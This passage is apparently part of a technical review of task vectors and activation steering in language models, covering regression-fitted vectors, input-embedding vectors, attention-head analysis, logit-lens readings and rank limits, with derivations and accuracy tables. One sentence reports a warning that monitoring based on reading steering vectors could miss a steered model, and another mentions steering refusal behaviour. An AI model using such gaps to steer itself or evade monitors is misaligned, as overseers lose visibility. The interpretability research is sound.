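where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second term penalises large entries. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

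−2(Y − WH)Hᵀ + 2λW = 0

W(HHᵀ + λI) = YHᵀ

W* = YHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The penalty is necessary because Kwon and colleagues use only 256 queries, while a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so HHᵀ has rank at most 256 and no inverse. Adding λI, with λ = 5, makes it invertible. For example, if each hidden state had one entry, and two queries had zero-shot states 1 and 2 and differences 2 and 4, the solution would be W* = (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2² + 5) = 1. Without the penalty it would be 2, which fits both differences exactly.

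Kwon and colleagues call the result a linear task vector, but what they fit and store is a map with 16.8 million entries. It produces a different vector for every query. An equivalent form of the solution makes this clearer:

W*h₀ = Y(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀh₀

The injected vector is a weighted sum of the 256 measured differences, and the weights depend on how the new query's state relates to the states of the training queries.

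This dependence on the query is essential to the method. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map averaged 75.2% accuracy over eight text-classification benchmarks. A fixed vector equal to the average difference scored 55.7%, below the zero-shot score of 63.5%. That result reflects the limit on fixed vectors at the last layer and doesn't apply to middle layers. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised accuracy to 77.7%. A 16-layer network reached 79.4% but took about 5.5 times as long to fit.

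Because the injection happens at the last layer, the whole method reduces to a change in the scoring step. With W_lm as the scoring matrix, the new scores are

W_lm(h₀ + W*h₀) = W_lm(I + W*)h₀

So a linear task vector is equivalent to a linear classifier on the zero-shot hidden state, trained to imitate the model's own ICL predictions. Its success shows that this state already contains much of the information needed to distinguish the classes. It is not evidence that the model compresses demonstrations into a vector that later layers apply, because no layers follow the point where the vector is injected.

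### Accuracy and cost of the linear map

The table gives average percentage accuracy on the eight benchmarks with 30 demonstrations. The second column shows the result of the better of two extraction methods, the original task vector and the averaged attention outputs of Li, Liu and colleagues, which beat function vectors in all five models.

| Model | Zero-shot | Best extracted vector | I2CL, fitted strengths | Linear task vector | Demonstrations |
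|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4 | 68.3 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 77.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 |

The average gain over the best extracted vector across these five models is 5.7 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues summarise it as 9.2%, which is the gain in Llama 2 13B alone. In the other four models it ranges from 2.9 to 7.9 points.

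The main comparison also left the strengths in I2CL at their starting values, to avoid gradient training. Fitting them raised I2CL's accuracy in Llama 2 13B, which has 160 strengths, from 60.4% to 80.5%, and moved I2CL ahead of the linear map in both Llama 2 models. The linear map was still clearly better in the three newer models.

Fitting to labels can work better than imitating ICL because it can bring out abilities that the demonstrations don't, while imitation is limited by the quality of the ICL it copies. On Subj, for example, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, Llama 2 7B scores only 54.5% with demonstrations. The linear map imitates those predictions and scores 50.3%, no better than guessing. I2CL fits its strengths using the demonstrations' correct labels and scores 81.6%.

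On the other hand, the linear map needs labels only for the demonstrations. Its score fell by about half a point when it was fitted on 128 unlabelled queries instead of 256, and by about three points with 64. When Kwon and colleagues gave all the methods the same 256 queries, with labels for every method except their own, the linear map still scored 75.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 72.6% for the best alternative. Fitting took 43 seconds, and each query then took 0.0226 seconds, almost the same as zero-shot. Compared with keeping the demonstrations in the prompt, the linear map saves enough time per query to make up for the fitting time after about 210 queries.

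Results are much weaker outside classification. On English-to-French translation, a map fitted and applied only at the first output token raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.4 to 30.5, compared with 35.7 with demonstrations. Mathematical word problems needed a map fitted and applied at every output token, which raised accuracy from 22.3% to 28.6%, compared with 49.7% with worked demonstrations. Fitting the map at the first token but applying it at every token reduced accuracy to 1.6%.

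Kwon and colleagues also report that their method had the lowest error among vector methods on two numerical tasks, where the model has to infer a function from 30 input–output pairs. Its mean squared error was 5.13 on linear functions and 3.45 on one kind of nonlinear function, compared with 3.97 and 3.33 for ICL. Given how they generate the data, always answering zero would have an expected error of 6 on the linear task and 3 on the nonlinear one. ICL did worse than that on the nonlinear task, so a vector had little to gain by imitating it there.

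### From a larger model to a smaller one

The same regression can take its targets from a different model. Hidden states of two models differ in size and meaning, but models with the same tokenizer give scores to the same tokens. Kwon and colleagues therefore fit a map M from the small model's zero-shot state h₀ to the difference in scores:

Mh₀ ≈ z_large, ICL − z_small, zero-shot

For a new query, they add Mh₀ to the small model's scores. The large model has to process only the 256 training queries.

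Fitting the linear map to targets from Qwen 2.5 72B, instead of to Qwen 2.5 7B's own in-context learning (ICL), raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.0%, with ten demonstrations on most benchmarks. This is close to the 80.6% that the smaller model reaches with demonstrations in its prompt. The largest gain was 23.7 points, on Subj. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points on TREC, which asks for the type of a question, because the larger model is worse at ICL on that benchmark (75.4% against 87.0%).

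In the method Kwon and colleagues describe as transferring task vectors, the small model gets a new linear classifier that imitates the large model's answers. No hidden state or vector moves between the models. The method is a form of knowledge distillation, an established technique in which one model learns from another's outputs. It is useful, but it doesn't show that the two models represent a task in the same way.

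### Two vectors at the input

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, return to training on labels but avoid the search for a layer. They add vectors to the input embeddings, which represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer, so every layer can respond to them. Their method, STAVE, has a readout vector r for the last token and the words that introduce the answer, and a context vector c for the rest of the query and any instruction. If N_r tokens receive r and N_c receive c, the new embeddings are

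e′ₜ = eₜ + r/√N_r for readout tokens

e′ₜ = eₜ + c/√N_c for context tokens

The square roots keep the total size of the change independent of the prompt's length.

To see why one shared vector isn't enough, let gₜ be the gradient of the loss at token t. If n tokens share a small vector of length ρ, divided by √n as above, the largest reduction in loss it can achieve is approximately

(ρ/√n) ‖Σₜ gₜ‖

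If only one of 100 tokens has a nonzero gradient, the shared vector has a tenth of the effect it would have if applied at that token alone. In one image-classification task, the readout tokens had 76% of the gradient but would have received less than 2% of a shared update.

A shared vector also has only one direction, but the two groups of tokens need different ones. Across 18 text tasks and five models, the two groups' gradients were nearly orthogonal, with cosines from −0.15 to 0.20. Using two vectors instead of one improved results by 43.7 points in the third of cases with the lowest cosines and by 27.5 points in the third with the highest.

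STAVE resembles a soft prompt, but it changes the embeddings of existing tokens instead of inserting new tokens. This lets it make the last token attend more to one query word relative to another in the first layer. Inserted tokens can't do this there, because they take attention away from all the original tokens in the same proportion.

Each training query appears both with and without demonstrations, and the losses on the two versions are added. This raised accuracy on the text tasks from 91.5% to 92.1% when the final prompt had no demonstrations, and from 88.9% to 92.2% when it had one.

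The text tasks are the 18 that Hendel and colleagues used, and the five models are from the same period: three Pythia models, GPT-J and LLaMA 7B. Average accuracy in the main comparison was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 12.5 |
| Function vector | 48.2 |
| Copied hidden state | 75.8 |
| Soft prompt, best of three positions | 83.9 |
| 15 demonstrations in the prompt | 90.8 |
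| SITE | 91.0 |
| STAVE | 91.5 |

STAVE beats ICL by only a small margin, and it trains on up to 256 labelled queries per task, whereas the prompt has 15. SITE takes its vectors from the attention heads of runs with demonstrations and learns only which heads to apply them to, yet it comes within half a point of vectors trained from scratch. The activations therefore seem to contain most of the information needed, and older methods seem to lose accuracy largely because of where and how strongly they inject it. As with I2CL, though, some information about the task may enter through the fitted choice of heads. Ding and colleagues didn't test STAVE against learned task vectors in a middle layer.

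Their savings are largest for models that also process images, since one image can take up hundreds of tokens. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Idefics2-8B scored 47.6% without demonstrations, 67.6% with 16 demonstrations and 73.4% with the two vectors. With the vectors, it began answering after 98 milliseconds, the same as without demonstrations, compared with 2.9 seconds with the 16 demonstrations.

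On the same task, Ding and colleagues found that before they added any vector, the correct answer's first token often already scored highest among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. Adding only the context vector ranked the correct answer first more often but rarely changed the output, whereas adding only the readout vector was enough to make the model answer. Much of the gain over zero-shot accuracy therefore comes from getting the model to respond in the expected form, and a smaller part from improving its choice of answer.

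## What an injected vector does in later layers

The layers above the injection turn a task vector into an answer that fits the query. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, by Yang, Cho and colleagues, traces how they do this. It uses learned vectors, which produce more accurate answers than extracted ones and so have a larger effect to trace. Most of the results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and some were also checked on seven other models.

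### The OV circuit

An attention head's value matrix V and output matrix O determine what the head writes once its attention weights are fixed. Researchers call this pair the OV circuit and treat it as a single matrix, OV.

Number the tokens of a zero-shot prompt from 1 to N, with the arrow at N. Write cⱼ for the weight that the arrow gives to token j, and hⱼ for the hidden state there. The head then adds this to the arrow's hidden state:

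a = Σⱼ cⱼ OV hⱼ

Injecting θ changes h_N to h_N + θ. If the weights stay the same, the new output is

a′ = Σ_{j<N} cⱼ OV hⱼ + c_N OV (h_N + θ) = a + c_N OV θ

The extra term, c_N OV θ, is the task vector multiplied by the OV matrix and scaled by c_N, the attention weight from the arrow to itself. For example, suppose OV turns θ = (1, 2) into (4, 0). If a head's weight is 0.3, it adds (1.2, 0), but if the weight is 0.02, it adds only (0.08, 0). Because θ stays in the running sum, heads in all later layers can add such a term.

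In practice the injection also changes the weights, say to c′ⱼ. Leaving out rescaling, the full change is

a′ − a = c′_N OV θ + Σⱼ (c′ⱼ − cⱼ) OV hⱼ

where the sum is the effect of attending to different tokens. That part seems to be small for at least one other kind of vector: Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, froze all attention weights while steering models towards or away from refusing requests, and performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families.

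### Rebuilding the effect from the heads

To test the OV route, Yang and colleagues multiplied θ by the OV matrix of every head above the injection layer and added up the results. They rescaled this sum to the length of θ and injected it in place of θ at the same layer. They also added θ to the final hidden state, to restore what the residual stream would have carried there unchanged, but leaving this out made almost no difference.

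In Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstructed vector restored much of the accuracy gain. It also worked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B, but not in Llama 3 70B or the two Llama 2 models.

The test follows the derivation only loosely. The sum ignores the attention weights, and it is inserted at a middle layer when heads would write its contents in much later layers, so the later layers process it all again. The test's success shows that the sum is a usable task vector, but not that θ works through these terms. Adding each layer's share at that layer would be closer to the derivation, but it gave lower accuracy, which the team attributes to the large differences in hidden-state size between layers.

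A similar reconstruction from feed-forward blocks recovered far less, and combining it with the OV sum brought no improvement. Feed-forward blocks may contribute more than this test suggests, because the team passed θ through each block on its own. In a real run, injecting θ changes a block's output by the difference between its output for h + θ and its output for h. Because the block is nonlinear, this difference can be very different from its output for θ alone.

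Removing heads gave a more consistent result. The team scored each head above the injection by

|a′| · |∂p/∂a′|

where p is the probability of the right answer with the vector in place. The score estimates how much p depends on that head's output. Setting the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero lowered accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10%. This held in all eight models, including the three where the reconstruction had failed. It shows that these heads matter for the answer, but not that they all matter because they read θ. Some may score highly because they bring information about the query to the final token.

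The high-scoring heads are mostly in the first layers after the injection. Five of the six Llama models (all but Llama 2 7B) also have a second, smaller cluster near the output, which is absent in Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B. Random heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, a common pattern called an attention sink. This leaves c_N close to zero, so these heads can pass on little of θ. The high-scoring heads give more weight to the last few tokens, as the derivation would predict. Their role differs from that of function-vector heads, which gather the task from demonstrations.

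### Rotation and stretch

The team next looked at how the vector's effect changes from layer to layer, using only SST-2, where the model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". They trained one vector for layer 8 and another for layer 24. After each injection, they read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer.

When the vector was injected at layer 8, the readings improved only after several more layers, whereas at layer 24 they improved at once. Reading the vectors themselves gave unrelated tokens for the early one and words related to the labels for the late one, though in Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B both gave many irrelevant Chinese tokens. Repeating the experiment at every second layer of Llama 3.1 8B showed that the switch from the early pattern to the late one happens between layers 18 and 20, which is also where hidden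 states in an ordinary run with demonstrations start to align with the label words.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the effect of transformer layers on an injected vector θ might be nearly linear, even though the layers contain many nonlinear steps. If so, each injection layer has a matrix W such that adding θ there changes the final hidden state by about Wθ. To fit W, they ran SST-2 prompts with and without θ and recorded the change bᵢ in the final hidden state for each prompt i.

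Injecting exactly the same θ every time would make the fit useless. With a penalty k on large entries, regression on n prompts would give

W = n / (k + n‖θ‖²) · b̄θᵀ

where b̄ is the average change. This matrix sends every input to the single direction b̄, so it says nothing about vectors other than θ. The team therefore added random noise to θ for each prompt, half as long as θ itself, and chose W to minimise the squared error

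Σᵢ ‖Wθᵢ − bᵢ‖²

They tested W by using it to build a new task vector. Let w₊ and w₋ be the rows of the scoring matrix for "positive" and "negative". If the linear account is right, injecting a vector v raises the sum of the two scores by

(w₊ + w₋) · Wv = Wᵀ(w₊ + w₋) · v

For a given length, the vector along Wᵀ(w₊ + w₋) raises this sum the most. When the team rescaled this vector to the length of θ and injected it, it matched the accuracy of θ at most layers in Llama 3.1 8B and the other models.

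A further check used a linear map fitted to predict the final hidden state from the whole hidden state at a given layer. On new prompts, applying this map before the scoring step gave much higher accuracy than scoring that layer's hidden states directly.

Any square matrix can be written as W = QΣ, where Σ stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes and Q rotates, and may also reflect, without changing lengths. Suppose hidden states had two entries and the answer words lay along the second axis. An early map might turn θ = (1, 0) into (0, 2), in which case Σ doubles its length and Q turns it by 90 degrees. A late map might turn (0, 1) into (0, 3), tripling its length without rotating it.

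The fitted matrices follow this pattern. Applying Q alone to an early vector turned it strongly towards "positive" and "negative", and the logit lens then gave task-related words instead of unrelated ones. The angle between θ and Qθ shrinks as the injection layer gets later, so late vectors are mostly stretched.

The early and late vectors were trained separately, so they don't show one vector at two stages. A vector injected at layer 24 has few layers left to rotate it, so training there favours one that already points towards the answer words. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained to improve reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that vectors trained at most layers shifted the output scores in a similar way. However, an early vector did not simply turn into the one trained for a later layer, so vectors can produce the same result through different computations.

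The matrix W is also less certain than its success suggests. It has 16.8 million entries, but the team fitted it on at most 1,000 prompts, the same ones used to train the SST-2 vector. They prove a bound on the reconstruction error, but the proof assumes more noisy vectors than the 4,096 entries in a hidden state. The injection test is therefore better evidence than the proof, and it supports the linear account more directly than the exact split into rotation and stretch.

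A more basic limit is that Wθ is the same for every query, so, like a fixed vector added at the last layer, it can't determine whether a review is labelled "positive" or "negative". The rebuilt vector is designed to raise the scores of both labels. On SST-2 this may be most of what is needed, because the model's hidden state already reflects the tone of the review and the model only has to answer with a label. For capitals, later layers have to combine θ with the query unless the zero-shot scores already favour the right capital. A fixed linear effect can't describe that combination.

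### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) covers many more tasks and seems at first to contradict the rotation account. It reports that vectors can steer a model to the right answer even when the logit lens doesn't show that answer at any layer. The 12 tasks include antonyms, capitals, past tenses, first letters and the typical colours of objects. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

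Nadaf uses the term "function vector" for the average hidden state over prompts with five demonstrations minus the average over prompts without any, rather than for a vector derived from selected attention heads. Nadaf added each vector at whichever layer and strength worked best. Every prompt also described the task in words, as in "The capital of France is".

For each task and model, the lens counted as successful if the right token was among its top ten for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows.

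| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not show it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected more cases where the lens succeeded and steering failed. The largest gap in steering's favor was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where steering reached 96.0% and the lens 4.7%. For capitals in the base Llama, steering reached 88.0% and the lens 5.6%. Nadaf states that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task in every model, but the detailed results include exceptions, such as English-to-Spanish translation in the base Mistral, where the lens scored 100% and steering 92%.

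These figures don't conflict with the rotation account, because the lens readings in the table come from prompts without the vector and only show that the answer was hard to read before steering. Two other findings fit the account well. Even vectors with over 90% accuracy read as fragments such as "deo" and "aber", much like the early vectors on SST-2. Where both layers could be identified, the best layer for injection was typically 12 layers below the first layer at which the lens showed the answer.

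Nadaf also tested this more directly by reading hidden states after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the vector for object colours raised the lens score from 1.2% to 91.8%, which is consistent with a rotation towards the answer words. In Llama and Gemma, the readings barely changed on the tasks where steering worked and the lens had failed. In the base Llama, the score for capitals did not exceed 7.8% at any later layer. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the hidden states, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or feed-forward blocks without leaving a readable trace.

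The Llama result probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the two scores cover different tokens. Steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens checked only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction. If the expected token is in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts, the model can't have produced it first in 88% of them. In about 80% of cases, then, the model must have started with something else, perhaps an article, a line break or a variant of the token that the check didn't count. A fair test would apply the lens at the position where the capital appears.

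Nadaf tested whether middle layers represent the answer in different coordinates by using a tuned lens, which adjusts a hidden state before the scoring step. Of 14 gaps, 13 remained. (The count is 14 instead of 10 apparently because this test scored the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment differently.) But this tuned lens could only rescale and shift each entry separately. It couldn't rotate the hidden state, as Nadaf acknowledges, so it couldn't undo the change that Yang and colleagues describe.

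A small neural network trained to read answers from hidden states closed five of the ten gaps. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, its top ten predictions included the right token 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens and 34.6% for a control network trained on shuffled labels. For colours, the trained network scored at least 82% in every model, but the control scored even higher because a few common colours fill most of a top-ten list.

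The five remaining gaps are weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because the network had to predict answers for words that were not in its training data, which contained fewer than 100 words per task. On past tenses in the base Llama, the network scored 5.6%, while the plain logit lens reached 67.8%.

The two papers are compatible on the evidence so far, but they don't confirm each other. Nobody has fitted the linear map on tasks like capitals or first letters, where the right answer changes with every query. The tokens read from a vector poorly predict whether it works, and Nadaf warns that safety monitoring based on such readings could fail to detect a steered model.

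### Features for recognising and executing a task

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to read a vector, without going through the vocabulary. It is a network trained to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. The directions dᵢ are called features, and many respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) decomposes task vectors into such features, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model.

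Running a task vector through the autoencoder gave mostly irrelevant features and weakened its effect. One reason is that the vector is an average over many prompts, unlike the single hidden states on which the autoencoder was trained. The team therefore adjusted the strengths by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(y | x, v) + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

on zero-shot prompts, where v is the vector rebuilt from the features. The penalty pushes unneeded strengths to zero. Across several Gemma models, this removed 50 to 80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect. Because the procedure uses correct answers, it can also bring in features that the original vector didn't rely on.

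Many of the remaining features respond just before the model has to perform the task. For example, an antonym feature responds to "and" in "hot and cold". Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of their total activation fell on the arrows. Adding a single feature to a zero-shot prompt usually improved predictions on its own task and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

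The study also found task-detection features, which respond once a task has been completed. In the colour prompt, these would be active at "Red" and "Green". Output tokens received 96.8% of the features' activation. The features worked best at layer 11, one layer before the execution features.

Removing the detection features made the matching execution features much weaker on most tasks, but not on naming a person's profession or forming gerunds. The team held the attention weights fixed during this test, so the effect must have passed through the heads' OV circuits, which determine what the heads write, and through the feed-forward blocks. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* likewise places function vectors largely in the step that gathers task information from the demonstrations.

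This suggests why an injection can replace demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has no completed examples to activate the detection features, but the task vector supplies the execution features directly at the arrow. Some tasks need more than one execution feature. Translations from English into different languages all use a general feature for producing foreign text, plus separate features that specify the language.

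## What a single vector can represent

Some tasks may need more information than one vector can supply. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, makes the most precise claim of this kind. It analyzes a simplified transformer and concludes that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration, so the vector should fail on two-way tasks, such as switching a letter to the opposite case. Vectors in Llama 7B do fail on such tasks. But the analysis would also rule out many tasks on which they succeed, so the failure probably has another cause.

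### From many demonstrations to one

Dong and colleagues replace words with vectors and tasks with matrices. Within a prompt, every input xᵢ has the output yᵢ = Wxᵢ, and W changes from one prompt to the next. The model must predict Wx for a new input x. Its attention layers leave out the softmax, which makes them simple enough to analyse. An empty token between each xᵢ and yᵢ stands in for the arrow.

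X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs, and Y is the matrix whose columns are the outputs. The argument has four steps.

1. In the first layer, the arrow token forms a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If the vector β contains the weights, the arrow's hidden state has two halves, Xβ and Yβ, each multiplied by a constant.
2. In a zero-shot prompt, this state acts as one demonstration, with the input Xβ and the output Yβ.
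3. An attention layer of this kind estimates W by taking one step of gradient descent from zero. The estimate is proportional to YXᵀ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for x is therefore a sum of the demonstrated outputs, in which yᵢ has the weight xᵢ·x.
4. With only the injected demonstration to go on, the estimate is, up to a constant,

   W′ = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so its outputs are all multiples of a single vector, Yβ. Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help, because Yβ is the only output they can use.

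Suppose the task is to swap the two entries of a vector, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). With both demonstrations in the prompt, YXᵀ is the matrix that swaps the entries. With β = (½, ½), the combined demonstration is (½, ½) → (½, ½), and W′ turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (¼, ¼). The combined demonstration is still a correct example of swapping, but it no longer shows which input goes with which output.

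The weighted sum in step 1 comes from a theorem about critical points, the settings of a model's weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. Training can end at such a point, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. In the small models that Dong and colleagues trained, attention between positions took the predicted form, though they had restricted the other matrices to multiples of the identity.

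They also found that information flows similarly in a pretrained language model. At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own demonstration. At layer 12, just below the best layer for injection, the final arrow drew on all the outputs. Changing a late demonstration altered the extracted vector more than changing an early one, as their theory predicts for models in which tokens can attend only backwards.

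This is fairly good evidence that the arrow combines information from all the demonstrations, but it may not simply sum their inputs and outputs. Dong and colleagues note that such a sum would explain why the logit lens shows possible answers in GPT-J's task vectors. It would not explain why LLaMA 13B's task vectors show descriptions of the task, such as "translate".

To test step 2, Dong and colleagues injected vectors into their small linear models. The error was about the same as with one ordinary demonstration. However, they tested only rank-one matrices W, so the result doesn't show how well a vector would work for a more complex task.

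### Why a rank-one map can't swap two words

A two-way task combines a task with its inverse, as in the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". The model has to map x to y and y to x. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can do this for nonzero vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

Any rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, so Wx = (b·x)a. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y are both multiples of a, and y = kx for some number k. Applying W to y gives

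x = Wy = kWx = ky = k²x

Since x isn't zero, k² = 1, so k is either 1 or −1. Both cases are possible because the matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to itself, and its negative sends x to −x.

Dong and colleagues identify y = x with copying and y = −x with antonyms. They expect task vectors to fail on all other two-way tasks.

### Two-way tasks in Llama 7B

The test used Llama 7B and vectors extracted from ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy for each direction alone and for the two mixed.

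| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, backward | Vector, two-way | ICL, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| English to Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| English to Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Present to gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Present to past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
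| Present to participle (go → gone) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Copying a letter | | | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonym | | | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The clearest result comes from changing letter case. The vector works well for converting to uppercase or to lowercase alone, but scores only 0.55 when the two are mixed, while demonstrations in the prompt give a perfect score. According to Dong and colleagues, the vector still lets the model produce the right letter, but not determine the right case. The vector still works for copying and antonyms, as they expected.

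Several other rows are weaker evidence because ICL accuracy is also low on the mixture. It is 0.83 from English to French and 0.82 from French to English, but 0.54 when the two are mixed. For the past tense, it falls from 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.52. If the model can't infer the rule from all ten demonstrations, a vector extracted from them has little to convey. Gerunds and plurals are more informative, since ICL accuracy remains at 0.80 and 0.76.

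If each vector carries out only one direction of the task, it should fail on the half of the queries that need the other direction, so its two-way accuracy should be about half its one-way accuracy. Averaged over the eight tasks above copying in the table, that gives 0.42, the same average that Dong and colleagues measured. This explanation fits the two-way scores better than their description of them as close to random guessing, which they put at 50%. Individual tasks score above or below half their one-way accuracy, so the exact match is partly luck.

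### What the rank limit would also forbid

A rank-one map can't do ordinary uppercasing either, which is a problem for the rank-one explanation. Dong and colleagues don't discuss this. All the map's outputs are multiples of Yβ. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change which token scores highest, so the map can give at most two different answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Its accuracy on the 26 letters could not exceed 2/26, or about 8%, while the actual vector scored 91%.

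Copying and antonyms are subject to the same limit as uppercasing. The proof covers only one pair of words at a time. A rank-one matrix can send one given letter to itself, but copying the whole alphabet takes 26 different answers, which exceeds the limit. Turning every vector into its negative, for antonyms, also requires a matrix of full rank. Taken literally, the theory predicts failure on essentially every task in the table, whether the task runs in one direction or both.

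Pretraining must therefore supply something that the linear model lacks, probably the function itself. Llama 7B has seen a great deal of text in both upper and lower case, so the vector doesn't have to contain the map from each letter to its capital. It only has to indicate that the task is uppercasing, as θ does in Hendel and colleagues' formula f(x; θ). The rank of W′ then no longer matters.

Todd and colleagues similarly argue that a function vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. Their evidence is that one function vector produces antonyms in both directions, which adding a fixed offset v to a word's embedding could not do. If "big" plus v gave "small" and "small" plus v gave "big", then 2v = 0 and the offset would do nothing. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) proves the same for every relation that leads back to its starting point after a finite number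 of steps, such as "the next day of the week".

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tested whether a function vector is just a list of likely answers by comparing it with other vectors built to decode the same way under the logit lens. Those that matched its top 100 words performed poorly, and those that matched it over the whole vocabulary still did worse than the original.

Two further results fit the idea that a task vector selects a function the model already knows. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* followed OLMo-7B through pretraining and found that distinct task representations developed together with the computations that use them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that injecting a weighted mix of three task directions steered a model accurately only when each direction matched its own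 task.

### Does the prediction still follow?

Once the model can use functions it already knows, the failure on two-way tasks no longer follows from rank. A weaker argument still applies if a task vector acts as one demonstration, because one pair can show only one direction, so the vector may fail on two-way tasks. For example, "a → A" fits both uppercasing and switching case, and a model that sees only this pair will probably choose uppercasing. "Happy → sad" is less ambiguous, because both words are adjectives and either could be the input.

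But results from Llama 13B cast doubt on the premise that a vector is as useful as one demonstration. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary ICL with that of injecting a vector extracted from ten demonstrations into a zero-shot prompt.

| Type of task | One demonstration | Task vector | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 69.5 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Letters and lists | 73.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
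| Translation | 57.8 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Word forms and antonyms | 56.2 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
| Two-way | 44.8 | 50.7 | 62.2 |

The vector is about as good as one demonstration on factual knowledge, slightly better than one on two-way tasks, and as good as three on word forms and antonyms. The pattern is much the same in Pythia 12B. Dong and colleagues report each vector's accuracy at whichever layer gave the best result. This favours the vectors somewhat, but it can't explain a gap of 29 points over one demonstration.

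The version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 is easier to reconcile with such results. Its revised abstract changes the hypothesis's name from "Linear Combination Conjecture" to "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the vector as one demonstration distilled from the original ones. A distilled demonstration could well be more useful than a randomly chosen one. However, the abstract still predicts failure on high-rank mappings and does not explain why one-way uppercasing, which is a high-rank mapping, should succeed.

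The pseudo sample may explain the failure more simply. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the correct answer for the pseudo sample "D" is lowercase. By the middle layers, the arrow has passed through many layers in which it could attend to "D", so its hidden state may already represent "make this lowercase" instead of "switch the case". The vector would then work for real queries in uppercase and fail for those in lowercase. Copying and antonyms would be unaffected because their queries don't fall into two groups that need different treatment. This would produce the halved accuracies in Llama 7B even if a single vector could represent "switch the case".

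An easy way to check this explanation would be to sort the existing results by whether the pseudo sample and the real query needed the same direction. If it is right, accuracy should be high when they did and close to zero when they didn't. A second test would be to use gradient descent to train a vector for the case-switching task. If its accuracy came close to the 1.00 that ICL achieves, one vector would be enough for the task, and the problem would be in the extraction. If even a trained vector stayed near 0.5, there would be a real limit on what one vector can do, though the rank-one argument still wouldn't explain it.

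### Injecting at every arrow

Dong and colleagues propose an improvement based on their theory. In the linear model, every arrow token acts as an additional demonstration, so they inject a vector at each one. For a prompt with N demonstrations and a query, they extract N + 1 vectors from separate prompts of ten demonstrations each and overwrite the hidden states at all N + 1 arrows in one layer. The table shows Llama 13B's percentage accuracy on the two-way tasks.

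| Demonstrations in the prompt | No injection | Last arrow only | Every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

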